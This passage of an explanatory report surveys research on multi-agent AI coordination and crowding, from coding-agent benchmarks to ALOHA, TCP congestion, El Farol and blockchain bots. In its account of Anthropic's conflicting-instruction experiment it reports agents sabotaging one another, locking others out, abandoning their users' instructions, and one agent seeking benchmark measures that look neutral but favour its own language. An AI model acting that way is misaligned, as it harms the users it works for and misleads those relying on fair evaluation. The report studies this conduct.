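*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used tasks that almost force agents to coordinate. Two agents each had to add a different feature to the same open-source library. The features in every task were compatible, but the human-written solutions conflicted in 77% of the 652 tasks. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code and could message the other. The researchers then merged the two patches and ran the tests for both features. Agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly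 half as often as a single agent that built both features.

The researchers also tested teams of three and four agents on 46 of the tasks, evidently easier ones. The table compares the results with two simple predictions calculated from the two-agent result. The first assumes that each agent has a fixed, independent chance of failing, and the second that each pair of agents has a fixed chance of clashing. In both, a single failure or clash makes the whole task fail.

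| Agents | Observed success | Predicted if agents fail separately | Predicted if pairs clash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68.6% | 68.6% | 68.6% |
| 3 | 46.5% | 57% | 32% |
| 4 | 30.0% | 47% | 10% |

The success rate fell faster than it would have if the agents had failed independently, but more slowly than the growth in the number of pairs would imply. Each additional agent cut it by about a third. With so few tasks, each percentage could be off by 13 or 14 points, so the pattern is suggestive at best. The models are also more than a year old, and Anthropic's game experiment shows how much a newer model can change the result.

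*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* tested teams of up to four agents in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, and gave teams and single agents the same computing budget. The results depended mainly on whether the task could be divided. On a financial analysis task, where agents could study regulation, company filings and operations separately, the best team structure raised performance by 81%. On a planning task in the video game Minecraft, where each step depended on the last, every team structure lowered performance by 39% to 70%. Team members in the Minecraft task looked up recipes and checked inventories, which a single agent could have done along the way.

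In that study, the number of agents had no significant effect on its own, but it did matter in combination with the skill of a single agent. Where one agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time, adding others tended to make things worse. Kim, Gu and colleagues report in the journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, that this threshold correctly predicted whether a team would help in 94% of validation cases on two sets of programming and command-line tasks. They present it as a practical rule, not a universal law. The study covered only one to four agents, so it is weak evidence about swarms of 80.

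Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, tested up to 32 agents, but they measured token use rather than failures. On eight web-development tasks, token use per agent fell as the number of agents grew to about eight, then rose. They attribute the rise to coordination, although their token counts could not separate coordination from the work itself.

### Agents with incompatible instructions

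The agents in the experiments so far had compatible goals, but Anthropic also ran an experiment with conflicting ones. It told three copies of the same model to convert the same backend, the part of an application that runs on a server, from Python to another programming language, and gave each copy a different language. Each copy started with no information about the others. Anthropic based the test on something it had seen in real use.

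Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model, each with three agents. Whichever model they ran, agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they grew more aggressive in sabotaging one another's work and protecting their own. Some episodes ended by force, when one agent locked the others out, and some through passivity, when all but one gave up. Others ended in a truce that all three accepted, and in the rest the conflict was never settled.

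With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or not at all. Some of the Mythos 5 truces came only after one agent had locked the others out, then reversed the lockout and negotiated. Anthropic warns that more capable agents can also take forceful action faster.

Even when the agents reached a truce, at least two of the three instructions had to fail, because one backend cannot be converted to three languages. In several Mythos 5 episodes the agents held a contest to see which version ran fastest, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions. The agent working in Rust had looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. In other episodes the agents explained the contradiction and asked a person to intervene. The dispute over Mathbot's links on Wikipedia was also settled by people, in that case the bots' operators.

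There were always three agents, so the differences in outcome reflect the models rather than density. A truce required every agent to agree, which might be harder with thirty agents than with three.

*CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from several companies on 600 rounds of conflict. In a typical round, another agent reports that a software update is working and urges the tested agent to send users to it, while a dashboard shows the update failing. The tested agent must find out which is true, undo the faulty update and complete the handover. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, completed 28.7% of rounds, although it passed about two thirds of the individual checks. Across the models, agents failed 58% to 72% of closing actions, such as releasing a lock on a shared resource or handing a task to the next agent.

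Models were better at finding contradictions than at resolving them. In scenarios with both kinds of round, they passed 28.1% of the rounds that required only an investigation and 11.0% of the rounds that required a fix. The size of the gap is uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 7 to 29 points after adjusting for rounds at the same positions in other scenarios. The other agents were only logs and messages, so the models could not negotiate with them, and Lai and colleagues did not vary how many there were. The study also had no conflict-free rounds for comparison, so some failures may reflect the general difficulty of the tasks.

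### Locks, ownership, hierarchy and forums

The software company Cursor tried several remedies in turn for conflicts between its agents as they built a web browser from scratch, a project that Fortune (2026) reported in January. According to Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, the agents at first had equal status and claimed tasks in a shared file, with a lock so that only one agent could change the file at a time. Agents kept the lock too long, failed to release it or edited the file without it. Even when they used it correctly, they spent most of their time waiting, and 20 agents produced only as much as two or three. The failed closing actions in CLASHarness suggest that unreleased locks remain a problem with recent models.

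Cursor next let agents read the file freely but rejected an edit if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This reduced the waiting, but no agent took responsibility for difficult work, and all of them tended to make small, safe changes.

Giving each agent its own files or lines reduces merge conflicts. In CooperBench, conflicts occurred in 29.4% of runs in which an agent sent a plan in its first turn and in 51.5% of the others. Runs without conflicts also contained more references to specific files and line numbers. These are correlations, but CooperBench also compared runs with and without messaging. Messaging significantly reduced conflicts for most models, but it did not significantly raise the success rate. Semantic conflicts can remain even when agents edit separate lines. In one case, two agents divided the lines correctly but never discussed which values their code should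 use.

Lyu and colleagues saw something similar in longer runs, where they told a main agent to use up to 20 others and never let two of them write the same file. At equal cost, these teams clearly beat a single agent at building a program for comparing files. When they built a compiler, all three team runs did worse than the single agent. The researchers note that splitting code into modules can break it where the modules depend closely on one another. File ownership also doesn't prevent conflicts caused by branches that have fallen behind the main branch, which are the likely source of many of the conflicts on GitHub. Agents need to update those branches before merging them.

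Hierarchy limits how many agents must keep track of one another. If all agents can talk to each other, the number of possible links grows roughly with the square of the number of agents, but if each talks only to a coordinator, it grows in proportion to the number of agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* allows a comparison on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. The last column estimates the extra work caused by coordination failures across all the study's tasks, with a single agent at 1.0.

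| Team structure | Problems solved, relative to one agent | Extra work from coordination failures |
|---|---|---|
| No communication between agents | −14.9% | 17.2 |
| All agents communicate with each other | −5.4% | 7.8 |
| Central coordinator | −3.1% | 4.4 |
| Coordinator plus some direct communication | −2.1% | 5.1 |

A coordinator appears to stop many errors from spreading, but the practical benefit is smaller than the last column suggests. Teams failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the rate of a single agent. Each model attempted only 20 of the programming problems, so the small differences between the three communicating structures could be due to chance.

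Instructions alone may not be enough to create a working hierarchy. In different versions of the instructions for its game experiment, Anthropic told agents to form their own teams, prescribed the teams, or appointed one agent as chief executive. The choice made little difference. Cursor had more success when it built the hierarchy into the software that ran the agents. Planners divided the project into tasks, and workers completed them without communicating with each other. Lin reports that hundreds of workers could then add code to the same branch with "minimal conflicts", but gives no count. Since Cursor also changed the models and instructions, the improvement may not be due to hierarchy alone.

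A hierarchy can also create a bottleneck. Cursor once sent all work through a single agent that checked quality and resolved conflicts. Hundreds of worker agents soon overwhelmed it, so the company removed it and let the workers resolve conflicts themselves.

The value of a shared forum is harder to judge because every swarm in Anthropic's game experiment had one. The forum did not prevent the older models' pull requests from piling up. The closest thing to a controlled test is the messaging in CooperBench, where agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages. Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs closely and attributed 42% of the failures to agents that received a clear account of a partner's work and then acted as if that work did not exist.

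Cursor eventually stopped trying to prevent every error. Lin's later account, *Towards self-driving codebases*, explains that when every change had to be perfect before an agent could submit it, one small mistake could halt the whole project, because many agents would rush to fix it and overwrite one another's repairs. Once Cursor tolerated small errors and left them for other agents to fix, the system reached about 1,000 changes an hour with a low, steady error rate. By then the main constraint was disk speed rather than conflicting edits, because several hundred agents were compiling the browser on one machine. Lin describes the error rate over time in one system, so this is not evidence that errors stay flat as the number of agents grows.

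## Crowding: many agents and a fixed capacity

Agents can interfere with each other even if they never edit the same file. Cursor's agents, for example, were slowed down by a shared disk. Overload occurs when demand on a shared resource exceeds its capacity. The capacity-to-population ratio, C/N, is the number of agents that a resource can serve at once (C) divided by the number that may request it (N). A low ratio does not cause overload by itself, because agents may seldom request the resource. The outcome also depends on how agents decide when to make a request and what they do if it is refused.

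### A radio channel that delivers less as demand rises

In 1970 Norman Abramson described ALOHA, a system in which many devices share one radio channel without a central controller. Each device sends a packet, a short block of data, whenever it has one ready. If two packets overlap, neither gets through. A device that receives no acknowledgement waits for a random time and sends the packet again.

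In *ALOHA Packet System With and Without Slots and Capture*, Roberts (1972) proposed dividing time into slots, each as long as one packet, and letting devices start sending only at the beginning of a slot. Two packets then overlap either completely or not at all. This halves the period in which another packet can spoil a transmission, which doubles the channel's capacity.

Let *G* be the average number of packets that all the devices together send per slot, including repeats. If many devices send independently, the chance that no other device uses a given slot is e^(−*G*). The average number of packets delivered per slot is therefore:

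*S* = *G* × e^(−*G*)

The maximum is 36.79%, at *G* = 1, as the University of Western Australia's *Slotted ALOHA (1972)* (2024) explains. The formula gives these figures:

| Packets sent per slot (*G*) | Empty slots | Slots that deliver a packet | Slots with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 30% | 9% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% |
| 2 | 14% | 27% | 59% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% |

An extra packet gets through if it lands in an empty slot, but if it lands in a slot with one other packet, both fail. At *G* = 1, empty slots and slots with one packet are equally common, so an extra packet is as likely to spoil another packet as to get through. At *G* = 3, slots with one packet are three times as common as empty ones, and most extra packets either spoil another packet or join an existing collision.

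Repeats can turn a brief burst of traffic into a lasting failure. The channel can deliver 0.3 packets per slot at two values of *G*, about 0.49, where each packet takes an average of 1.6 transmissions, and about 1.78, where each takes nearly six. If new packets arrive at 0.3 per slot and a burst pushes *G* above 1.78, the channel delivers packets more slowly than they arrive. The backlog then grows, and the repeats push *G* higher still. Roberts noted that the system is unstable in this range and also when operators run it at its maximum. He suggested running it at a load where half of all transmissions succeed, which delivers about 35% of the channel's capacity.

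*G* measures density because it depends on the number of devices and how often each one sends. At low density, collisions follow the pair-counting rule. Doubling *G* from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the share of slots with a collision nearly fourfold, from 0.5% to 1.8%. At higher density, repeat transmissions create a threshold beyond which the channel stops working properly. Both results come from a formula that assumes independent senders, not from an experiment that varied the number of devices.

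If capacity instead grows with the population, the failure rate per agent can stay almost flat. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (Polenakis, Kastampolidou and Andronikos, 2026) describes a puzzle in which *N* customers choose among *N* restaurants. Each restaurant can serve one customer, and nobody eats at a restaurant that several customers choose. If everyone chooses at random, 39% of customers eat when there are 10 and 37% when there are 100. The share stays at about 37% in larger populations, for the same mathematical reason as in ALOHA. Customers who learn from experience can raise it to between 50% and 80%.

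### Congestion collapse and back-off

In October 1986, the speed of data transfer between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. The two sites were 400 yards apart. In *Congestion Avoidance and Control*, Jacobson and Karels (1988) blamed much of this "congestion collapse" on how computers implemented the internet's transport protocols, the rules for sending data reliably.

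Under the main protocol, TCP, a sender starts a timer when it sends a packet and resends the packet if no acknowledgement arrives in time. Delays become longer and more variable as a network fills up. At 75% of capacity, a packet's round-trip time can vary by a factor of sixteen. The timer suggested in the TCP standard could adapt to loads of at most 30%. Above that, senders resent packets that were still waiting in a queue. The duplicates lengthened the queue, more timers ran out, and the network used much of its capacity to carry data that would have arrived anyway.

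Jacobson and Karels improved the timer and changed how senders react to a loss. Each sender limits how many packets it has in transit. It halves this limit when a timer runs out, and raises it by about one packet per round trip while acknowledgements keep arriving. It starts a new connection with a single packet in transit, and waits exponentially longer between repeated attempts to send the same packet. Senders cut back quickly and speed up slowly because a network fills easily but takes a long time to clear its queues. These rules damp congestion by making senders respond to each loss by reducing the traffic that caused it.

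The researchers tested the new rule for reacting to losses by having four pairs of machines transfer files at the same time over one slow link. Without the rule, 4,000 of the 11,000 packets sent were repeats, and the transfers wasted a quarter of the link's capacity. With it, 89 of 8,281 packets were repeats, and the transfers used the whole link. Both runs had four senders, so the test shows the effect of the rule, not of density.

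In a theoretical argument, Jacobson and Karels compared an internet gateway, which passes packets between networks, to an ALOHA channel. They argued that when the number of competing senders is unknown and keeps changing, only exponential back-off has any hope of working. Even exponential back-off cannot guarantee stability with an infinite number of senders, although it comes close. In practice, back-off lets the link keep delivering useful data as senders join, though each sender gets a smaller share of the link.

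Back-off does not ensure equal shares. In the test with the new rule, two transfers ran at about 8 kilobytes per second and two at about 4.5. Jacobson and Karels thought only gateways, where the traffic comes together, had enough information to enforce fairness. They expected gateways to protect themselves by dropping most of the packets from senders that ignored the rules. Later designs were also meant to react before any packets were lost. According to Systems Approach's *How Congestion Control Saved the Internet*, researchers began in 1994 to treat rising delay as an early sign of congestion.

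### The El Farol problem

TCP senders all follow a rule designed for the good of the network. In *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, Arthur (1994) studied agents that instead predict for themselves whether a resource will be too crowded. His example was El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe with music on Thursday nights. In his version, 100 people decide each week whether to go, and the evening is enjoyable only if fewer than 60 turn up. They cannot consult one another and know only the attendance in past weeks.

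A forecast of the bar's attendance will be wrong if everyone shares it. If all 100 people expect a quiet night, they all go and the bar is packed, and if they all expect a crowd, they all stay home and it is empty. People therefore need to disagree about how many will come, even though they all have the same information.

Arthur simulated the problem with 100 agents. Each had a set of forecasting rules, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks", and acted on whichever had been most accurate so far. Average attendance settled at 60. Individual agents kept switching rules, but at any time about 40% of the rules in use predicted more than 60 people and 60% fewer. This split corrected itself because if 70% of the rules predicted a crowd for a while, only about 30 people came, which favoured rules that predicted low attendance.

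Attendance averaged 60 but kept moving above and below that figure, so overload still occurred. Arthur did not vary the number of agents, so the simulation does not show whether those swings would be larger or smaller in a bigger population.

### Agents that ask at random

Such agents can be judged against how often a resource would be overloaded if no agent predicted anything. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, use a baseline in which each agent independently requests the resource with probability C/N. Demand then averages C, with a standard deviation of √(C(1 − C/N)).

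With four agents and room for two, each agent in effect flips a coin. Of the 16 equally likely outcomes, four have three agents asking and one has all four asking, so overload occurs 5/16 of the time, or 31.25%. The same formulas give the other rows of this table, in which there is always room for half the agents:

| Agents (N) | Capacity (C) | Chance of overload | Standard deviation of demand, relative to capacity | Requests beyond capacity, as a share of all requests |
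|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 31.25% | 50% | 19% |
| 20 | 10 | 41% | 22% | 9% |
| 100 | 50 | 46% | 10% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 49% | 3% | 1% |

Overload becomes more frequent as the population grows, because demand is less likely to match capacity exactly. Exactly two of four agents ask 37.5% of the time, but exactly 50 of 100 ask 8% of the time. But overload also becomes smaller relative to capacity. Demand exceeds capacity by more than a fifth in 31% of rounds with four agents, and in less than 2% of rounds with 100.

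The effect of adding agents therefore depends on what happens when the resource is overloaded. If any excess spoils the round for everyone, as at El Farol, the failure rate rises from 31% with 4 agents to 46% with 100. If the resource serves as many agents as it can and turns the rest away, the share of requests refused falls from 19% to 4%. The average number of refusals per round still rises, from about 0.4 to 2, but the number of agents rises 25-fold, so the failure rate per agent falls.

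Large populations also benefit more from spare capacity. Mori and Johnson point out that agents can always reduce overload by asking less often, though this leaves some capacity unused. If each agent asks 40% of the time instead of 50%, the chance of overload falls from 31% to 18% with four agents, and from 46% to about 2% with 100.

In these examples capacity grows with the population. If capacity instead stays at two while the population grows from 4 to 100, overload hardly changes (32% of rounds) as long as each agent cuts its requests to 2% of rounds. But each agent is then served much less often, and agents have to know how many others there are to set this rate. If they keep making requests in half of rounds, eight agents are enough to overload the resource in 86% of rounds. The baseline also assumes that agents choose independently, and correlated choices can remove much of the advantage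 of a large population.

### The minority game

The physicists Challet and Zhang introduced the minority game in *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game* (1997), simplifying the El Farol problem to study what happens when agents try to outguess one another. In each round, an odd number of agents choose between two sides, and each agent on the less popular side wins a point. With 1,001 agents, at most 500 can win. If 900 choose the same side, only 101 win, and 399 possible points go unclaimed. Larger fluctuations in the number of agents on each side therefore waste more of the resource.

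The agents know only which side won in each of the last *m* rounds. There are 2^*m* possible histories, or eight if *m* is 3. A strategy is a table that lists a choice for each history. Every agent receives a few random strategies at the start and follows whichever would have won most often so far. Challet and Zhang ran the game with 1,001 agents and found that fluctuations shrank as memory grew from 6 rounds to 8 and then 10.

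Savit, Manuca and Riolo, in *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses*, varied both the memory and the number of agents, from 11 to 1,001, with two strategies per agent. They found that the variance of attendance divided by the number of agents depended, to a good approximation, only on the ratio of possible histories to agents, 2^*m*/*N*. The system behaved in two different ways:

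- When the ratio is high, the game is uncrowded. Agents do better than if they flipped coins, and fluctuations grow only with the square root of *N* if memory stays fixed. At very high ratios, they approach the coin-flipping level from below.
- When the ratio is low, the game is crowded. Fluctuations grow in proportion to *N* and become much larger than those of coin-flipping.

Agents used the resource best at a ratio of about 0.5, where the two phases meet. They began to do worse than coin-flipping at a somewhat lower ratio. With 101 agents, they did best with a memory of 6 (a ratio of 0.63) and still beat coin-flipping with a memory of 5 (0.32), but did much worse with short memories.

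Savit and colleagues explain the large swings in the crowded phase as a form of herding. When a history first occurs, the agents split almost evenly. Suppose side A wins. Every strategy that would have chosen A after that history gains a point, so the next time the same history occurs, any agent with at least one such strategy uses it. With two random strategies each, about 75% of agents have such a strategy, so they crowd onto side A and lose. The strategies that favoured side B then gain a point, which levels the scores, so the agents split almost evenly at the third occurrence. The follow-up paper, *The Structure of Adaptive Competition in Minority Games*, shows the same alternation in a game with 101 agents and a memory of two rounds.

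With 1,001 agents, this herd puts about 750 on one side, 250 more than an even split. If each agent flipped a coin instead, the larger side would typically exceed an even split by about 16. Adding agents does not average out the herd's swings, because new agents respond to the same history in the same way.

The game always has room for almost half the agents, so C/N hardly changes as the population grows. Agents instead crowd into a limited range of possible reactions. With few possible histories, strategies can differ in only a few ways, so many agents in a large population end up behaving alike. Challet and Zhang saw an extreme case when they let copies of the best player take over the population, causing enormous waste.

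In the original simulations, fluctuations relative to coin-flipping fell at first as agents were added, starting from a level close to coin-flipping. They rose steeply once the ratio of histories to agents dropped below about 0.5. With a memory of six rounds, there are 64 histories, so the turning point comes at roughly 130 agents. Some later summaries get the direction wrong. Polenakis and colleagues, for example, write that volatility is high with few agents and drops as agents increase. The simulated agents were very simple, but the simulations varied the number of agents directly and show that the same rule can work well at one density and badly at another.

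### Trading bots on blockchains

Measurements of trading bots on blockchains show how agents filled a shared resource and what happened when operators enlarged it. A blockchain is a public record of transactions that many computers maintain together. Each block of transactions can hold only a limited amount of computation, measured in units called gas. The networks Base and OP Mainnet process transactions more cheaply than the main Ethereum blockchain.

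The bots look for tokens that sell at different prices on different exchanges. The industry calls this kind of profit maximal extractable value, or MEV. On networks such as Base, the bots cannot see other people's transactions before a block is published, and by then the opportunity has usually gone. So they send large numbers of transactions that check prices while the block is being built, trade if they find a profitable gap and otherwise do nothing. Flashbots' *MEV and the Limits of Scaling* (2025) examined one bot that sent about 350 unsuccessful transactions for every successful one. Including its failures, the bot used about 132 million gas per successful trade, whereas a simple trade of this type needs about 200,000.

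According to Flashbots, such bots used about 56% of the gas on Base in February 2025 and paid 14% of the fees. Flashbots develops auctions that would replace this competition, so it benefits if the problem looks serious. But *Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s*, a separate academic study, found similar shares of gas use in the first quarter of 2025, with 51% on Base and 55% on OP Mainnet.

At first, adding capacity did not relieve the crowding. Between November 2024 and February 2025, total use of Base rose from 15 million gas per second to about 26 million, while non-bot use stayed at roughly 12 million. From the end of February, non-bot use began to grow more in line with the total, as speculative trading in "memecoins" declined and left the bots fewer opportunities.

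*Blockspace Under Pressure* (Wang, Saraf and colleagues, 2026) covers a longer period and shows a similar but less extreme pattern. Bots absorbed about half of the capacity that Base added from March 2024 to early 2025. From March 2024 to the peak in June 2025, bots' gas use grew 184-fold, while other use grew 11.4-fold. Across 912 days, a 1% higher capacity target was associated with 1.64% more gas use by bots. Trading activity changed over the same period as capacity, so this correlation does not prove that capacity caused the increase. However, when Base cut its target from 70 million to 50 million in June 2025, bots' use fell by 34% and other use by 24%, which also suggests that bots take a disproportionate share of added capacity.

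Wang and colleagues explain this with a model of when another attempt is worth making. Suppose that bots place *S* attempts at random positions in a block, and that the first attempt after an opportunity appears captures it. The opportunity is equally likely to fall in any of the *S* + 1 gaps before, between and after the attempts, and every bot misses it only if it falls in the last gap. The attempts therefore capture an average of *S*/(*S* + 1) of the value, or 1/(*S* + 1) per attempt. Bots keep adding attempts until the average value captured per attempt equals the cost of an attempt. If the opportunities in a block are worth $10, there will be 99 attempts when each costs 10 cents and nine when each costs $1.

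In this model, extra capacity lowers the price of a transaction while space is scarce and makes more attempts worthwhile. The bots' share of each additional unit rises until the block has room for every attempt that is worthwhile at the minimum price. Any capacity added beyond that point goes unused. If ordinary demand and the value of opportunities grow together, the bots' share levels off instead of approaching 100%.

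The model assumes that anyone can enter the competition on equal terms, but Flashbots traced more than 80% of the bot traffic on Base to two operators. Large operators might therefore keep some profit that competition would eliminate in the model. The concentration also makes the number of operators a poor measure of density here. Neither study measured how crowding changed with the number of bots.

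Raising the price appears to have worked better than adding capacity. Base introduced a minimum gas price in December 2025 and raised it in several steps. The bots' share of gas fell from 27% before the change to about 10% by late February 2026, and was mostly below 10% from March to June. The bots' gas use fell by 40% and 55% after the first two steps, while other use grew. The bots' use rebounded after the next two steps, possibly because volatile prices created more opportunities. Operators of another network, Arbitrum, doubled an existing minimum in January 2026. Over the next 90 days, the bots' use fell by 23% and other use by 16%.

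## Crowding among LLM agents that reason alike

LLM agents may choose less independently than agents that request resources at random. Many of them run on the same few models, with similar instructions and the same information, so they may all request the same resource at the same moment.

### How correlation changes demand

Suppose that each of *N* agents requests a resource with probability *p*, and let *r* be the correlation between the choices of any two agents. The choices are independent if *r* is 0 and always identical if it is 1. Each agent adds *p*(1 − *p*) to the variance of total demand, and each pair of agents adds 2*rp*(1 − *p*). There are *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs so, as Mori and Johnson show:

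variance of demand = *Np*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*N* − 1)*r*]

If 100 independent agents each make a request half the time, the standard deviation of demand is 5 requests. If *r* is 0.1, the standard deviation is about 16.5, even though any two agents make the same choice only 55% of the time instead of 50%. In the table below, capacity is half the number of agents, and each agent makes a request half the time. The last three columns give the standard deviation of demand relative to capacity.

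| Agents | Capacity | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.01 | *r* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 50% | 51% | 57% |
| 20 | 10 | 22% | 24% | 38% |
| 100 | 50 | 10% | 14% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 3% | 10% | 32% |

With correlation, the swings as a share of capacity level off at the square root of *r* in this example, rather than shrinking towards zero. In a large population, their absolute size therefore grows in proportion to the number of agents. A correlation that has little effect among four agents can cause most of the swing among a thousand.

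When average demand equals capacity, correlation in a large population makes overloads larger but not much more frequent. With 100 agents, demand exceeds capacity in just under half of rounds whether or not the agents are correlated. But correlation makes spare capacity much less effective at preventing overloads. If each of the 100 agents asks 40% of the time instead of 50%, the chance of overload falls to about 2% when the agents are independent, but only to roughly 25% when *r* is 0.1.

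Agents can also fail together when *r* is zero. If 100 agents each independently request a resource 75% of the time, and it has room for 50, they will overload it in almost every round because they share a bias toward requesting it. The excess demand again grows in proportion to the number of agents. Reasoning alike can cause both correlated choices and a shared bias, but making the agents' choices more independent fixes only the correlation.

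### Three or four agents and one resource

Mori and Johnson ran 43 experiments in which three or four agents played a version of the El Farol game for 30 to 100 rounds. The agents knew the capacity and the number of players, saw recent attendance and could not communicate. An agent won a point if it asked for a place when there was room or held back when there was not, and lost a point otherwise. Prompts gave many of the agents a personality, such as optimistic or risk-averse.

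With four agents and room for two, larger models overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds and smaller models in 53.8%. Agents deciding by coin flip would have overloaded it in 31.25%. Mori and Johnson suggest that more capable models find the same patterns in the attendance record and so make the same choices.

They also warn that model size may not explain the gap, because the runs differed in other ways, including the personalities and the method of adding randomness. They report no confidence intervals. The larger models were GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the smaller ones were GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since superseded all six.

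Correlation alone cannot explain the result for the larger models, whose agents must have asked too often. Each overload took at least three requests, so overload in 72.5% of rounds implies an average of at least 2.2 requests per round. The average would be two if each of the four agents decided by coin flip. Four independent agents that each asked about 74% of the time would have produced the same overload rate.

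The personality prompts had a similar effect. In groups of three sharing a resource with room for one, risk-averse agents overloaded it in 25% of rounds, contrarians in 70%, agents told to expect trends to continue in 81%, and optimists in 89%. Yet Mori and Johnson measured little correlation between the agents in these groups. Three independent agents that each request the resource 80% of the time would overload it in about 90% of rounds, so a shared bias is enough to explain even the optimists' rate. Each run had only three or four agents, so the experiments can't show how overload changes as a population grows.

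### Seven small models and the capacity-to-population ratio

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) varied the ratio of capacity to population (C/N) more systematically. Seven agents used small language models, such as GPT-2, to compete for a resource with room for between one and six of them. Each model received recent demand as a string of digits and predicted the next digit, without reasoning in words. A program then turned the prediction into a probability that demand would stay within capacity. "Followers" requested the resource with that probability, "anti-followers" did the reverse, and other agents fell in between.

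Johnson compared five levels of sophistication:

| Level | Agents | Overload when capacity is scarce |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coin-flippers that ask with probability C/N | Lowest |
| 2 | Identical models that adjust their disposition as they play | Highest |
| 3 | Different models with no learning | Between levels 1 and 5 |
| 4 | Different models that learn | Higher than level 5 |
| 5 | Different models that learn and form groups | Lower than level 4 |

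The coin-flippers had the least overload when C/N was below about 0.5, while levels 4 and 5 had almost none when it was above about 0.6. Johnson also found the crossover near 0.5 in populations of 11 and 15.

The crossover comes from how the agents divided. At level 5 they usually split into three followers, three anti-followers and one loner. Because the two groups tended to make opposite choices, demand stayed around three or four regardless of capacity. A capacity of four or more was usually enough to meet that demand, but a capacity of one or two was not.

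Small groups also limit the swings in demand. A group that always acts together adds either all its requests or none, so it contributes variance in proportion to the square of its size. Seven agents acting as one contribute 7² = 49 units. Two groups of three and a single agent contribute 3² + 3² + 1² = 19 if they choose independently, and seven independent agents contribute 7. With room for two, overload was 11.9 percentage points lower at level 5 than at level 4. This protection lasts only if groups stay small as the population grows. If 100 agents formed two groups of 50, the variance would be 5,000 units, compared with about 300 for groups of three.

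Johnson concludes that sophistication hurts when resources are scarce and helps when they are abundant. The claim about scarcity is weaker than it sounds, because the best performer was a coin flip already set to the right probability, while the other agents had no information about the capacity or the population size. Johnson advises a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations to run identical cheap software, yet identical models that learned did worst of all. "Sophistication" in the study means diversity, learning and group formation among very small models, not greater ability. Johnson co-founded a consultancy that advises on AI deployment, but it did not fund the study.

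Johnson also reports that some agents did well while the system failed. When the resource had room for only one agent, followers at level 5 won 84% of rounds, although the resource was overloaded in 92% of rounds. However, an agent also won if it held back during an overload, so nearly all these wins came from staying away from the resource rather than using it.

The experiment varied density mainly through capacity, with six capacities tested for the main population and only three population sizes. It therefore supports a threshold in capacity per agent, but gives little evidence about what happens when population and capacity grow together.

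### Agents and people on two roads

A traffic game offers better evidence on population size. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 agents running GPT-5.4 mini choose between two identical roads on each of 60 simulated days. A road took 20 minutes when nearly empty and 100 minutes if everyone used it, so an even split gave everyone a 60-minute journey. If each agent had chosen by coin flip, the average journey would have taken 60.8 minutes.

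| What the agents received | Average travel time (minutes) |
|---|---|
| Only their own recent travel times | 96 |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 71 |
| A tip naming yesterday's less crowded road | 64 |
| The tip, plus a warning that many others would follow it | 95 |

When the agents knew only their own travel times, nearly all of them changed roads every day, so the crowd moved back and forth. After the warning was added, about 96% stayed on one road because they expected the other to fill up. Ezaki and colleagues extended these runs to 100 days and the pattern held, even though an agent that switched alone would typically have cut its journey from 95 minutes to 26.

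The researchers also ran the game with 20 agents, and average times were again 71 minutes with yesterday's times and 95 with the warning. Travel time depended on the share of agents using a road, so capacity grew with the population. With coin flips, the average delay beyond 60 minutes would fall from 2 minutes with 20 agents to 0.8 with 50, while the total delay would stay at 40 minutes. With the warning, the average delay stayed at 35 minutes and the total rose from 700 minutes to 1,750. With either yesterday's times or the warning, the delay per agent therefore stayed the same and the total grew in proportion to the population, but this result comes from one model at two population sizes.

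Groups of 20 people who received the tip and the warning averaged 62 minutes. Some people usually took the recommended road and others usually avoided it, whereas 98 of 100 agents followed the tip on fewer than 10% of days. Ezaki and colleagues then replaced some of the people with agents:

| Agents among 20 players | Everyone (minutes) | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62 | – | 62 |
| 5 | 61 | 61 | 61 |
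| 10 | 62 | 67 | 57 |
| 15 | 71 | 80 | 44 |
| 20 | 96 | 96 | – |

With up to 10 agents, people kept the average delay low by taking the road that the agents avoided. With 15, too few people remained to balance the roads. The agents' own delay rose steadily as similar agents replaced people, well before the overall average showed a problem. The all-human and all-agent groups played at other times and under different incentives, so the first and last rows are only a rough comparison.

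The warning had a smaller effect in the same direction on other models, adding 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 minutes for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Reasoning before answering cut GPT-5.4 mini's average under the warning from 92 minutes to between 70 and 75. But the newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, crowded one road even when it received only the tip. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports that, in another task, seeing others' recommendations moved models without reasoning 2.4 to 3.2 times as far from their independent judgment as it moved reasoning models. These results do not support a general rule that smarter agents crowd more.

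### Current models and two servers

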